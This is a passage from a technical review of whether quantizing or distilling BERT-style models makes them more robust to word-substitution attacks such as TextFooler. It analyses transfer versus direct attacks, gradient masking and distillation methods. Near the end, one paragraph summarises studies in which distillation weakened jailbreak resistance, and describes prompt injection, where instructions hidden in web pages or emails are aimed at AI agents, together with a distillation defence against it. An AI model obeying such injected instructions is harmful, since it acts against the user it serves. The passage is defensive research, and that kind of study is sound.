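Quantization-aware training produced another 8-bit model, which was slightly less robust than the teacher. It also scored below the teacher on SST-2, at 6.6%. That model started from pre-trained BERT instead of the fine-tuned teacher, so it differs from the first quantized model in more than when the rounding happened. The models in the next two rows allow a closer comparison because they started from the quantized teacher itself. Another round of fine-tuning lowered the quantized teacher's score from 40.2% to 7.1%, and a round of distillation lowered it to 7.5%. Xu and colleagues list both resulting models at 1.8 times the original teacher's speed, the same as the quantized teacher, so they were apparently still 8-bit.

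In the last two rows, Xu and colleagues reversed the order, distilling first and quantizing last. Scores were high again, even though one of these models has only six layers. Models scored well whenever quantization was the final step and poorly whenever training followed it.

Regularization would explain only part of this pattern. It would explain why more training removes the gain, since the model could overfit again. But a regularizer normally improves accuracy on unseen clean data, or at least does little harm, and here clean accuracy fell by 2.4 to 3.8 points each time rounding came last. Quantization-aware training also gave no protection, although it exposes the model to rounding at every step and so ought to regularize it more than a single conversion at the end.

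The three high scorers are also all slightly altered copies of models that worked well before rounding, and none was trained to cope with the change. On MNLI, the quantized teacher gave a different label from the original on 10.4% of ordinary sentences. Rounding that changes this many labels can also distort the measurement of robustness.

### Examples built against another model

Neshaei and colleagues tested both models on the same ready-made adversarial examples, so the attack on at least one of them was transferred from another model. That was probably the quantized model, because the original models' very low scores suggest that the examples were built to fool them.

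In one of their examples, the attack changed "a refreshingly novel ride" in an SST-2 film review to "a refreshfully novel twit" and also changed two earlier words. BERT classified the altered review as negative, and the quantized BERT classified it as positive. Neshaei and colleagues present this as a success for quantization, but no further swaps could be tried on the quantized model.

Such examples are fragile because TextFooler stops as soon as the predicted label changes, and it chooses among successful swaps by closeness in meaning rather than by how strongly they mislead the model. The resulting sentence is therefore often just across the model's decision boundary, and a small change to the model can restore the original label.

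The size of this effect can be worked out with invented but plausible numbers. Let the margin be the probability of the correct label minus the highest probability of any other label. A positive margin means a correct answer. Suppose an attacked sentence has a margin of −0.05 on the original model, and rounding shifts margins by a random amount with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1. The sentence returns to the correct side if the shift is greater than 0.05, which is half a standard deviation. For a normal distribution,

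P(shift > 0.05) = 1 − Φ(0.05/0.1) = 1 − Φ(0.5) ≈ 0.31

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. About 31% of the successful attacks would fail on the quantized model by luck alone. An unaltered sentence with a margin of 0.9 is nine standard deviations from the boundary, so rounding would almost never change its label, and clean accuracy would hardly move.

This is enough to produce the whole reported gain for BERT on SST-2. The attack fooled the original model on 94.12 − 5.99 = 88.1% of reviews. If the quantized model classified 31% of those correctly, it would score about 33% without being any harder to attack. It actually scored 27.00%, which requires classifying only 24% of them correctly.

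Compression also changes answers on ordinary text, mainly where the model's leading answers are close in probability. TechTalks' *Why accuracy is a misleading metric when evaluating compressed LLMs* (2024) reports that researchers who counted these changes, or "flips", in larger models explained them by this gap in probability, which they called the "top margin". An adversarial search is designed to produce sentences with small margins.

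Random rounding doesn't explain every figure, however, because a shift that is equally likely to go either way can correct at most half of the fooled examples. Under PWWS, BERT's score on SST-2 rose by 43.7 points, or 53% of the 82.1 points that the attack had removed. Rounding may have pushed these sentences towards the correct label more often than away from it, or the quantized model may have earned some points on reviews that the original got wrong before any attack. Under PSO, the rise was only about 10% of the loss. Attacks that push examples different distances past the decision boundary would produce such a difference, but Neshaei and colleagues don't report margins.

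The comparison with adversarial training has the same weakness. The paper doesn't say which examples the retrained BERT was tested on. If TextFooler searched directly against that model but not against the quantized one, the retrained model's test was harder.

Raina and colleagues measured how much a transferred attack can overstate a text model's robustness. They used a DeBERTa model that adversarial training had made extremely overconfident. Its accuracy on film reviews was 52.47% under TextFooler examples built against an ordinary DeBERTa. When they corrected its confidence scores and attacked it directly, its accuracy fell to 18.36%, almost the same as the ordinary model's 17.82%. The two models had been trained separately, so they differed more than a model and its quantized copy would, and the gap between transferred and direct attacks could be smaller for quantization.

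Adversarial examples also transfer poorly between image classifiers of different precisions. In *Impact of Low-bitwidth Quantization on the Adversarial Robustness for Embedded Neural Networks*, Bernhard, Moellic and Dutertre (2019) attacked full-precision models and models with 1 to 4 bits, and found that examples built against one often failed on another. They suggest that rounding can map an original value and its altered version to the same integer, which erases the attacker's change. The models were also most vulnerable in nearly unrelated directions. They trained their quantized models at low precision from the start, so some of the mismatch may come from separate training.

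The gains that Neshaei and colleagues report would hold against an attacker who has only the public original model, but an attacker who can query the quantized model can continue the search until its predicted label changes.

### A direct attack with an odd query count

The transfer objection probably does not apply to Xu and colleagues, who seem to have attacked the quantized model directly. They report a separate query count for it (91.6, against 89.6 for the teacher), which they would not have if they had reused adversarial examples made for another model. However, the paper doesn't describe how they ran TextFooler on the quantized model.

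The query count is puzzling, since failed attacks should take more queries than successful ones. Failures rose from about 10% of attacks on the teacher to 50% on the quantized model, yet the average grew by only two queries. If the average number of queries per success was the same for both models, and likewise per failure, then a failure took only about five queries more than a success. Yet the truncated model and the teacher differed by nearly 12 queries, with only about four points between their success rates. The SST-2 figures are less strange. Quantization added 5.2 queries as the success rate fell by 21 points, which by the same calculation implies about 25 extra queries per failure.

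The MNLI texts are short, so successful attacks may already have tried most of the words. Alternatively, some searches may have stopped after finding an altered sentence that changed the label, but were scored as failures when the software checked the sentence again. Their query counts would then be those of successful attacks. This could happen only if the quantized model gave different answers to the same sentence at different times.

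Dynamic quantization sets the scale for activations while the model runs. If the software computes one scale for a whole batch of sentences, each sentence's rounding depends on the others in the batch. Suppose a layer's values run from −2 to 2 for one sentence, so the rounding step is 4/255, or about 0.016. If another sentence in the batch has a value of 6, the range becomes −2 to 6 and the step doubles to about 0.031. TextFooler tests many candidate sentences for each word, which an implementation may batch together, while a final check might run the chosen sentence alone. The model could therefore misclassify a sentence near the decision boundary during the search but classify it correctly in the final check.

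This explanation also fits the order of the steps, because quantization-aware training can learn fixed scales that don't vary with the batch. But it is an inference, and neither paper tests it. Xu and colleagues don't say that their scales were dynamic, but they follow Q8BERT, an earlier 8-bit version of BERT, which Neshaei and colleagues cite as a precedent for dynamic quantization. Anyone with the quantized model could check the explanation in minutes by running the same attacked sentences alone and in several batches.

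### Attacks that lose their way

A direct attack can also fail because quantization interferes with the search for a damaging change, an effect that image researchers call gradient masking. Many image attacks follow the gradient step by step, which measures how the model's error changes when each pixel changes slightly. Rounding turns a smooth error curve into a series of flat sections. The gradient is zero on these sections, so the attack has no direction to follow even when a damaging change is close by.

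*Robustness to distribution shifts of compressed networks for edge devices* (Shen, Edalati and colleagues, 2024) reports an extreme case. A strong gradient-based attack cut the accuracy of ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, to 0.00%. After 8-bit post-training quantization, the same attack left accuracy at 87.90%, barely below the clean accuracy of 88.26%. Accuracy was also exactly 87.90% under a much weaker version of the attack and under both strengths of a second attack. An attack that works should do more damage when it is allowed larger changes to the image. Shen and colleagues attribute the result to gradient masking.

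They also tried a gradient-free attack that adds random black and white pixels. At its stronger setting, quantization helped two of their five networks and hurt three. ResNet-18 rose from 31.67% to 44.84%, while the much deeper ResNet-152 fell from 65.12% to 58.72%.

TextFooler uses no gradients either, but it chooses words by how much the model's confidence changes, and this signal can fail in a similar way. Bernhard and colleagues tested ZOO, an image attack that nudges a pixel up and down and compares the model's outputs. Against models with activations of 2 to 4 bits, ZOO left accuracy at 73% to 83%, compared with 0% for the full-precision model. A nudge either stayed within one rounding step and had no effect, or crossed into the next and had a misleadingly large one. An attack that estimated gradients as if the rounding were absent cut the same quantized models' accuracy to between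 5% and 9%, so they were about as vulnerable as the full-precision model.

This is less likely to happen to BERT at 8 bits, because replacing a word changes the activations much more than slightly changing a pixel does, and 8 bits provide 256 levels where 4 bits provide 16. It can't be ruled out, though, since neither BERT study examined how quantization changed the confidence scores that guide the search.

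Those scores can also mislead an attack when the model is overconfident. When Raina and colleagues made BERT overconfident by rescaling its confidence, as described earlier for DeBERTa, its accuracy rose from 21.01% to 45.84% under TextFooler and from 21.20% to 53.25% under PWWS. Its answers on ordinary text did not change. These gains are similar in size to those reported for quantization. For DeBERTa, Raina and colleagues also compared how TextFooler ranked the words of each review before and after the rescaling. The average rank correlation was only 0.29, where 1 would mean the same order, so the attack often started with the wrong words.

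An attacker can undo this by choosing a temperature that makes the confidence scores informative again. Raina and colleagues give two ways to find it. The simpler one fits the temperature to ordinary labelled examples, so that predictions made with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. The slower one searches for the temperature that makes the attack most successful. The attacker uses the rescaled scores only to find adversarial examples, then submits these to the unmodified model. For the overconfident DeBERTa, the simpler method alone brought accuracy under TextFooler back to 17.82%.

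Raina and colleagues did not test quantized models, and the evidence that quantization distorts confidence enough to matter is mixed. The quantized teacher's probability loyalty was 80.8%, below that of every unquantized model Xu and colleagues tested, so its probabilities had changed considerably, but loyalty doesn't measure whether they became more or less confident. The head-pruned model that was distilled and then quantized had a higher loyalty of 86.3% but almost the same apparent robustness. A poorly guided search should also take more queries, but the number of queries on MNLI hardly rose.

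### What image models show when the attack works

Studies of image classifiers disagree about how quantization affects robustness, even apart from masking. A review of these studies, *Relationship between Model Compression and Adversarial Robustness* (2023), lists both harmful and beneficial effects. The results conflict partly because the attacks differ in strength.

*Defensive Quantization* (Lin, Gan and Han, 2019) found that ordinary quantization made image models easier to fool. At 5 bits, the network kept its clean accuracy (94.7%, against 94.8% at full precision), but its accuracy under attack fell from 39.3% to 30.2%. Lin, Gan and Han attribute this to rounding, which tends to erase small disturbances and magnify larger ones. If values are rounded to whole numbers, a change from 3.2 to 3.4 disappears because both become 3, but a change from 3.4 to 3.6 grows from 0.2 to 1 because the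 values become 3 and 4. A disturbance tends to grow as it passes through the layers, so one that rounding would have erased in the first layer can become large enough to be magnified in a later one.

Li, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Impact of Quantization on Adversarial Robustness*, attributed much of the remaining disagreement to differences in procedure, especially whether and when a model had adversarial training. They found that without such training, lower precision helped against very weak attacks but not against attacks of normal strength. Quantizing a model to 8 bits after training barely changed its robustness. In their closest parallel to the BERT experiments, an image classifier without adversarial training, clean accuracy fell from 92.15% at full precision to 91.98%, and accuracy under a normal-strength attack was 0.00% at both precisions. An adversarially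 trained model quantized the same way scored 46.58% under attack, compared with 46.43% before.

Further training on ordinary images, with quantization simulated, then reduced the robust model to 0.03%. Xu and colleagues saw a similar drop when they fine-tuned their quantized BERT. However, Li and colleagues' model had learned its robustness from attacked images before quantization, while BERT had no such training and reached 40.2% only with the rounding. The image results make a large real gain from 8-bit rounding alone less likely, but they don't prove that the BERT gain is false, because swapping words in a text is a different kind of change from altering an image.

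### The test that would decide it

Attacking both models directly, then testing each on the adversarial examples made against the other, would distinguish robustness from failed transfer. Neshaei and colleagues' figures for BERT on SST-2 under TextFooler appear to provide half of the results needed. The last two columns show roughly what the other half would be under each explanation.

| Model tested | Examples built against | Reported accuracy | If quantization protects | If transfer explains the gain |
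|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 5.99% | | |
| Quantized | Original | 27.00% | | |
| Quantized | Quantized | Not reported | Well above 6% | About 6% |
| Original | Quantized | Not reported | Low | About 27% |

The last row tests examples built against the quantized model on the original. If these also fail to fool the original, it would look as "robust" as the quantized model did, even though its precision hasn't changed.

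A researcher who attacks the quantized model directly should fix the activation scales beforehand, or process one sentence at a time, so that the same sentence always produces the same output. The researcher should also rescale confidence scores before the search, as Raina and colleagues recommend for all robustness tests. Researchers have already attacked quantized models of source code directly, by renaming identifiers instead of swapping synonyms, so a direct search is practical.

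If a gain remained after these controls, one more would show whether it came from low precision. The researcher would keep the original model at 32 bits, add random noise about as large as the rounding errors to its weights and activations, hold that noise fixed during the attack, and run the same search. If the noisy 32-bit copy scored as well as the 8-bit model, that would mean the disturbance caused the gain and 8-bit storage had no special benefit.

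## Distilled students with different training methods and architectures

Xu and colleagues' distilled students were all easy to fool, but they were made using only a few of the methods for distilling BERT. Two other studies from 2021 looked at whether a more robust student would result from changing the training, in one study, or the student's architecture, in the other.

*How to Select One Among All?* (Li, Rashid and colleagues, 2021) compares training methods for students with BERT-base as their teacher. Most of the students had DistilBERT's size and starting weights, so size can't explain the differences between those students. The same-size control is DistilBERT fine-tuned on the correct labels without a teacher.

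### Annealing-KD, MATE-KD and ComKD

A student sometimes learns less from a larger and more accurate teacher, a problem that Jafari, Rezagholizadeh and colleagues (2021), in *Annealing Knowledge Distillation*, call the capacity gap. Their method, Annealing-KD, starts from a weakened version of the teacher's outputs and strengthens it gradually:

1. The software multiplies the teacher's raw scores by Φ(T) = 1 − (T − 1)/τ. The temperature T starts at its maximum, τ, and falls to 1. If τ is 10, raw scores of 4, 2 and 0 shrink to 0.4, 0.2 and 0 at the start and return to full size at the end.
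2. At each temperature, the student learns to match the scaled scores by minimising the squared differences between them and its own.
3. After the last temperature, the student trains on the correct labels alone.

Annealing-KD uses no altered text. Rashid, Lioutas and Rezagholizadeh (2021), in *MATE-KD*, added some with a second network, the generator, which writes sentences on which the teacher and student disagree:

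1. The software hides about 30% of the tokens in a training sentence x. The generator, a pre-trained language model, fills the gaps to make a new sentence x′.
2. The teacher and student both classify x′. For a few steps only the generator trains, and it learns to increase KL(t(x′) ‖ s(x′)), the difference between their answers.
3. The student then trains to reduce L = ⅓ · CE(y, s(x)) + ⅓ · KL(t(x) ‖ s(x)) + ⅓ · KL(t(x′) ‖ s(x′)). The first two terms are ordinary distillation, and the third applies it to the generated sentence.
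4. The two kinds of training alternate, so the generator keeps finding new disagreements as the student improves.

The generator often changes a sentence's meaning. In one film review, it turned a "surprisingly faithful" remake into a "surprisingly terrible" one. This does no harm, because the student learns from the teacher's answer to the new sentence, not from the old label. But the method corrects the student only where it disagrees with the teacher. If a swap fools both in the same way, the third term is close to zero and the student learns nothing useful. BERT itself is easy to fool, so a student could match this teacher perfectly and still be easy to fool too.

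Much of MATE-KD's benefit comes simply from training on varied text. On MNLI, a student scored 84.1% with plain distillation, 85.3% when the generator was not trained to find disagreements between teacher and student, and 85.8% with the full method. On SST-2 the scores were 92.5%, 93.1% and 94.1%, so training the generator to find disagreements added more than on MNLI. Rashid and colleagues did not test their students under attack.

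ComKD, which Li and colleagues designed, combines the two methods. In its first phase, the generator writes new sentences while the student learns to match the teacher's scaled scores on both the original and the generated text:

L = ½ · ‖c · z_t(x) − z_s(x)‖² + ½ · ‖c · z_t(x′) − z_s(x′)‖²

Here z_t and z_s are the raw scores of the teacher and student, and c rises from 0.1 to 1. In the second phase, the student trains on the original sentences and their correct labels. On MNLI, the first phase took 30 passes through the data and the second took 10.

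### One pool of attacks for every model

To compare robustness, Li and colleagues built a single test set from attacks on all of their models:

1. Each of six models came under attack from TextFooler on GLUE's development data, with changes to at most 15% of the tokens.
2. For each altered sentence, the software compared two vectors from the attacked model, one for the original text and one for the altered text. These were the vectors for the marker at the start of the text, from which BERT's output layer predicts the label. It kept the sentence if their cosine similarity was above 0.5 and no higher than 0.99.
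3. It ranked the remaining sentences and took the best 1,000 per model for the three large tasks and the best 200 for the others.
4. All six models then classified the combined pool, which had 6,000 sentences or sentence pairs for each large task and 1,200 for each small one.

The published clean averages cover nine tasks, but the pool covers only seven. The table therefore adds clean averages for those seven, and averages without CoLA, in which the model judges whether a sentence is grammatical. ALP-KD trains each student layer to match a weighted mixture of the teacher's layers.

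| Model | Clean, nine tasks | Clean, seven tasks | Pool, seven tasks | Clean, without CoLA | Pool, without CoLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher (BERT-base) | 80.3 | 82.6 | 80.2 | 86.5 | 87.0 |
| DistilBERT, fine-tuned | 77.3 | 78.9 | 75.9 | 83.5 | 84.5 |
| ALP-KD | 78.7 | 80.7 | 77.0 | 85.5 | 85.3 |
| Annealing-KD | 79.3 | 81.5 | 78.4 | 85.8 | 87.2 |
| MATE-KD | 80.5 | 82.9 | 79.2 | 86.6 | 86.5 |
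| ComKD | 80.7 | 83.0 | 79.9 | 87.0 | 86.6 |

Li and colleagues conclude that ComKD is the most robust student and that adding generated text helps more than changing the training schedule. But the methods raised scores on the pool about as much as on clean text. ComKD beat the fine-tuned DistilBERT by 4.1 points on clean text and 4.0 on the pool, and Annealing-KD beat it by 2.5 points on each. We would expect similar gains if the students were more accurate overall but no more resistant to attack.

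CoLA accounts for nearly all of the drop between clean text and the pool. The teacher's CoLA score, a correlation with the correct labels, fell from 59.5 to 39.2. Without CoLA, the teacher did slightly better on the pool than on clean text, and Annealing-KD overtook ComKD. CoLA is also poorly suited to word-substitution attacks, because swapping a word can make a sentence ungrammatical, which changes the correct answer. Li and colleagues print an altered sentence from another task that begins "I thinks this is a good newspaper".

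### Attacks that fooled no model

On MNLI, BERT-base scored 89.8% on the pool of supposedly adversarial sentences and 84.6% on clean data, so the pool was easier for it than ordinary sentences. An equal share of the pool was built against each of the six models. If every sentence had fooled the model it was built against, no model could have scored above 83.3%, but all six scored between 87.3% and 91.7%.

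The pool was weak. The six models misclassified 10.2%, 12.7%, 10.6%, 9.4%, 8.3% and 9.1% of its sentences. These rates add up to 60.3%, so even if no two models had misclassified the same sentence, all six would have classified about 40% of the sentences correctly.

The similarity filter may be the cause. A successful attack has to move the model's vector far enough to change the label, but the filter limits how far it can move. If "best" means most similar, the ranking favours the sentences that moved it least, which are least likely to have fooled the model. TextFooler also normally attacks only sentences that the model classifies correctly at first, which would leave many difficult sentences out of the pool.

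Most of the successful sentences were transferred attacks, since five sixths of the pool came from other models. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *RoSearch*, measured how much an attack weakens when it transfers. On SST-2, a direct TextFooler attack reduced the accuracy of two distilled students to 7.1% and 6.2%, but the same students correctly classified 53.7% and 56.4% of the examples that had fooled BERT. Each student correctly classified 56.5% to 61.0% of the examples that had fooled the other.

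These figures allow a rough estimate of accuracy on a pool of only successful attacks. A model would score 0% on the sixth of the pool built against it and perhaps 54% to 61% on the rest, or between 45% and 51% overall. On the SST-2 pool, Li and colleagues' models scored between 82.1% and 84.5%. Guo and colleagues also found no correlation between robustness to direct attacks and robustness to transferred ones, so the pool's ranking of models might not hold under direct attack. Li and colleagues could have checked this without generating new attacks by scoring each model separately on the attacks built against it.

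### Students of a larger teacher

Li and colleagues repeated the comparison with RoBERTa-large, a 355-million-parameter variant of BERT, as the teacher. The students started from DistilRoBERTa, which has six layers and 82 million parameters.

On HANS, the benchmark of sentence pairs with shared words, the teacher scored 78.2%, the fine-tuned DistilRoBERTa 58.6% and ComKD 68.6%. ComKD closed 10.0 points of the 19.6-point gap between the fine-tuned model and the teacher. It closed a similar share of the gap on ordinary MNLI data (3.4 of 6.4 points). On PAWS, which also tests whether a model relies on shared words, ComKD closed only 0.4 of 8.5 points, while MATE-KD closed 3.5.

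The HANS result may also vary between training runs. Rashid and colleagues reported 66.6% for MATE-KD, while Li and colleagues got 63.6% with the same teacher and student. ComKD leads MATE-KD by 5.0 points using the lower figure, but by only 2.0 using the higher.

Wrong labels may explain why the teacher and all four students scored between 36.6% and 37.5% on the MNLI portion of the attack pool, despite very different clean accuracies. Guessing among the three labels would give about 33%. In one pair printed by Li and colleagues, the premise calls a newspaper "pretty good" and the hypothesis adds that its comics section is the writer's favourite. The label is "entailment", but all five models answered "neutral", which is correct because the premise doesn't mention comics. In another pair, the premise is that some islands now belong to France and the hypothesis is that the island agreed to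 join. ComKD got credit for answering "entailment", although the premise doesn't mention an agreement.

### Searching for a robust architecture

Most students of BERT inherit its architecture, a stack of identical attention layers. Guo and colleagues instead let a program design the student. In their method, RoSearch, a student is one block of layers that repeats three to eight times. Each block has up to four layers between its input and output, and information can flow between them in any pattern that contains no loops. The program chooses each layer from four types:

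- **Self-attention** relates each word to all the others, as in BERT.
- **Convolution** combines each word with its neighbours.
- **Separable convolution** does the same with fewer weights.
- **Gated linear units** compute two versions of the input and use one to control how much of the other passes through.

The program also chooses the width of each layer and how a layer combines several inputs. It searches by evolution:

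1. It creates 100 architectures by making random changes to the simplest one.
2. It trains each by distillation from a fine-tuned BERT, then attacks it directly with TextFooler.
3. It gives each a fitness score, F = A + R − 2P, where A is clean accuracy in percent, R is after-attack accuracy in percent, and P is the number of parameters in millions.
4. It draws two architectures at random, discards the less fit one, and adds a slightly altered copy of the fitter one. It then trains and attacks the new architecture and repeats this step until fitness stops improving.

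The table compares the resulting students with BERT and two other students on SST-2 and AG News, a set of news articles on four topics. AdaBERT is a small student from an earlier architecture search for accuracy and efficiency alone. Guo and colleagues also fine-tuned the models marked "Adversarial" on attacked examples. The attack success rates are calculated from the two accuracies, and all figures except parameter counts are percentages.

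| Data and model | Parameters (millions) | Clean accuracy | After-attack accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, BERT | 110 | 92.3 | 12.4 | 86.6 |
| SST-2, BERT, adversarial | 110 | 92.1 | 21.3 | 76.9 |
| SST-2, BERT-PKD | 67 | 90.7 | 6.2 | 93.2 |
| SST-2, BERT-PKD, adversarial | 67 | 83.7 | 14.0 | 83.3 |
| SST-2, AdaBERT | 6.4 | 89.0 | 7.1 | 92.0 |
| SST-2, AdaBERT, adversarial | 6.4 | 73.4 | 22.0 | 70.0 |
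| SST-2, RoSearch | 24 | 84.1 | 45.8 | 45.5 |
| AG News, BERT | 110 | 95.0 | 27.0 | 71.6 |
| AG News, BERT, adversarial | 110 | 94.0 | 35.8 | 61.9 |
| AG News, BERT-PKD | 67 | 94.8 | 18.7 | 80.3 |
| AG News, BERT-PKD, adversarial | 67 | 90.0 | 19.3 | 78.6 |
| AG News, RoSearch | 16.9 | 90.3 | 47.8 | 47.1 |

RoSearch's students had by far the highest after-attack accuracy, with less than a quarter of BERT's parameters. On SST-2, the adversarially trained BERT-PKD had almost the same clean accuracy as the RoSearch student (83.7% and 84.1%) but scored 31.8 points lower after the attack, so low clean accuracy alone doesn't explain RoSearch's advantage.

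### What eight points of clean accuracy buy

Guo and colleagues describe the drop in accuracy as low, but on SST-2 the RoSearch student misclassifies 15.9% of ordinary reviews, compared with 7.7% for BERT. Whether that is worth the added robustness depends on how much of the input comes from attackers. If that share is f, BERT's overall accuracy is 92.3(1 − f) + 12.4f and the student's is 84.1(1 − f) + 45.8f. The two are equal when

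f = (92.3 − 84.1) / [(92.3 − 84.1) + (45.8 − 12.4)] = 8.2/41.6 ≈ 0.20

The student is therefore more accurate overall only if attackers write more than about a fifth of the input. The threshold is 14% if the alternative is BERT-PKD. Few applications face attacks that often, but the student might still be worth using in a security filter at a much lower attack rate if one successful attack does far more harm than one mistake on ordinary input.

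This student does not clearly come out ahead on the fitness formula either. With the weights that Guo and colleagues give, the student scores 84.1 + 45.8 − 48 = 81.9. AdaBERT scores 89.0 + 7.1 − 12.8 = 83.3, even though TextFooler overturned 92% of its correct answers. Guo and colleagues may have picked the student from several good candidates for its robustness, or the printed weights may be wrong.

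A more serious concern is that the search may have found models that TextFooler searches badly, rather than robust ones. Guo and colleagues used TextFooler both to select the students and to evaluate them. Evolutionary search favors anything that raises after-attack accuracy, including the kind of overconfidence that made TextFooler less effective in Raina and colleagues' tests. The gains in those tests were 25 to 37 points, a range that includes the RoSearch student's 33-point lead over BERT on SST-2. A second attack, with rescaled confidence scores, would show whether the students are actually robust.

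They also found that architectures from the SST-2 search tended to be more robust if they had more than three layers per block and a moderate number of connections. Convolution and gated linear units were associated with higher clean accuracy but lower robustness, and a moderate number of attention layers with the reverse. These correlations don't establish which features improve robustness, because each new architecture is an altered copy of an earlier one. A layer type in one successful ancestor would appear in many robust descendants whether or not it helped.

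### Can a student inherit robustness?

A simpler approach would be to make the teacher robust and distil it as usual. Goldblum, Fowl and colleagues (2019) found in *Adversarially Robust Distillation* that student image classifiers can inherit much of a teacher's robustness, even if they train only on clean images. Guo and colleagues could not reproduce this with text. Adversarial fine-tuning raised BERT's after-attack accuracy on SST-2 from 12.4% to 21.3%, but an AdaBERT student of this more robust teacher scored 7.3%, compared with 7.1% for a student of the ordinary teacher. Adding the attacked sentences to the distillation data raised these scores to only 7.9% and 7.6%.

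In *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, Lee and Chung (2026) offer an explanation for similar failures in image models. They trained each of four networks 60 times, with several robust training methods, and looked for training images that every version misclassified under attack. The smallest network had 8,979 of these "unlearnable" images and the largest had 1,559. A large teacher can be confident about such an image because of features that a small student cannot represent, so the student memorises noise to match the teacher's confidence. They proved that this happens in a simplified two-layer network, and found in experiments that teachers less certain about the unlearnable images produced more robust students.

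AdaBERT has about a seventeenth of BERT's parameters, so a similar mismatch is possible. But Lee and Chung's students were trained on attacks against themselves, while Guo and colleagues' extra training sentences came from attacks on BERT. Since AdaBERT already correctly classified more than half of the attacks that fooled ordinary BERT, training on the extra sentences may have done little to fix its own weaknesses.

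### Which version of the text the teacher reads

If the teacher is fragile, it matters whether it reads the original or the altered text. In MATE-KD, teacher and student both read the altered sentence, so the student also learns any mistakes the teacher makes on it. Goldblum and colleagues' method for image models gives the altered input only to the student and trains it to match the teacher's answer to the original:

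KL(t(x) ‖ s(x′)) in place of KL(t(x′) ‖ s(x′))

The student then learns to answer an altered input as if it were unaltered, and even a teacher that is easily fooled can provide a good target. With text, however, the alteration may make the original answer wrong, as when "faithful" was changed to "terrible" in the description of a remake.

One way around this is to alter the word vectors slightly instead of swapping words. In *Adversarial Data Augmentation for Task-Specific Knowledge Distillation of Pre-trained Transformers* (2022), Zhang, Naresh and He shifted the student's word vectors in the direction that most increased the difference between its output and the teacher's output on the original text. With BERT-base as the teacher and a 66-million-parameter student, this raised the student's average GLUE score from 82.3 to 83.6. They report only clean scores, and their shifts were tiny (at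 most 0.00001 long), so the result doesn't show that the student resists whole-word swaps.

A student can, however, improve on difficult text without improving on clean text. Stacey and Rei (2023), in *Distilling Robustness into Natural Language Inference Models with Domain-Targeted Augmentation*, distilled BERT into a TinyBERT with 4.4 million parameters and gave extra weight to training examples that the student got wrong. They tested it on SNLI-hard, a benchmark that excludes sentence pairs whose label a model could guess from a shortcut. Accuracy on SNLI-hard rose from 60.0% with ordinary distillation to 65.9%, while accuracy on the ordinary test set stayed at 80.3%. This is better evidence of robustness than ComKD's result on the pool, where the gain matched the gain on clean text. The teacher still scored much higher on SNLI-hard, at 80.3%.

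Stacey and Rei also used GPT-3 to generate about 48,000 sentence pairs in the styles of text that MNLI covers. When the student learned from the teacher's predictions for these pairs, its accuracy on styles absent from the new data rose from 57.7% to 59.9%. When a student without a teacher learned from GPT-3's own labels instead, accuracy fell from 55.5% to 46.5%. As in MATE-KD, the teacher's predictions made text without reliable labels usable for training.

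Distillation can also weaken the safety training of chat models. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) reports that training students on a teacher's responses made them easier to jailbreak, although the training was meant to help them resist jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get harmful answers. This happened partly because training amplified the teacher's own weaknesses. Removing borderline examples from the training data reduced the damage and in some cases reversed it. In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026), students refused fewer harmful requests after distillation on ordinary, harmless instructions, especially when the training text used a chat format.

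Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues (2026) got much better results in *RAISED* by giving the teacher only clean text. They studied prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email that an AI agent will read. The teacher and student start as copies of the same model, so the distillation doesn't compress it. The teacher completes a task from clean documents, and the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities for every next token, sometimes from the clean documents and sometimes from copies that contain an injection. Unlike a swapped word in a film review, an injected instruction doesn't change the user's task, so the teacher's original answer remains correct.

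For Gemma, a 12-billion-parameter model from Google, this cut the attack success rate from 39.5% to 1.0% on a standard set of agent tasks. The share of tasks it completed when not under attack fell by only one point, compared with seven for an equally robust rival defence. Because the student kept its full size, the experiment doesn't show whether a much smaller student could learn the same resistance. Dhouib and colleagues also used attacks written without reference to the defended model, so the 1.0% is little evidence of how well it would resist an attacker who searches for injections that work against it.

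## Distilled and pruned BERT on test sets built to defeat shortcuts

A compressed model can also fail on sentences that nobody has attacked. Du and colleagues compared BERT-base with distilled and pruned versions on HANS, FEVER-symmetric and PAWS, three benchmarks on which common shortcuts often give the wrong answer. They fine-tuned every model on the ordinary training data for MNLI, FEVER or QQP and used the benchmarks only for testing. They trained each model for five epochs (passes through the data) at the same learning rate and averaged the scores over three runs.

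### The shortcuts that HANS targets

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, generated HANS from 30 sentence templates, with 1,000 pairs from each. Two of the pairs are:

- "The lawyer was advised by the actor" and "The actor advised the lawyer". The first sentence entails the second.
- "The doctors visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctors". The first sentence does not entail the second.

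A model that answers "entailment" whenever the words overlap gets the first pair right and the second wrong.

HANS also tests for two narrower versions of this shortcut. In one, the model predicts that a sentence entails any unbroken run of its words, for example, that "The senator near the lawyer danced" entails "The lawyer danced". In the other, it predicts that a sentence entails any clause inside it, for example, that "If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist" entails "The actor slept".

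Models learn these shortcuts because they usually work on MNLI. McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 training pairs in which the word-overlap shortcut gives the right answer and only 261 in which it gives the wrong one. In 133 of those 261, the first sentence contains a negation that the second lacks. A model can get those 133 pairs right with another shortcut, by answering "contradiction" whenever this pattern appears.

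Half of the pairs in HANS are true entailments, so a model that always follows the shortcuts scores 50%.

### Relative bias

Compression usually costs a little accuracy everywhere. To separate that general loss from a loss of robustness, Du and colleagues first calculated the share of its clean accuracy that each model loses on the benchmark:

Δ = (clean accuracy − benchmark accuracy) / clean accuracy

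They then divided the compressed model's Δ by BERT-base's and called the result relative bias. A value above 1 means that the compressed model loses a larger share of its accuracy than BERT-base does. For BERT pruned to 40% sparsity, the calculation on MNLI and HANS is:

- BERT-base: (84.2 − 59.8)/84.2 = 0.2898
- Pruned BERT: (84.0 − 54.7)/84.0 = 0.3488
- Relative bias: 0.3488/0.2898 = 1.204

The table gives accuracy in percent and relative bias averaged over the three tasks. The paired scores are for the Wikipedia and Quora parts of PAWS (Quora is the source of QQP) and the two versions of FEVER-symmetric. The last two models are the same-size controls for the distilled ones.

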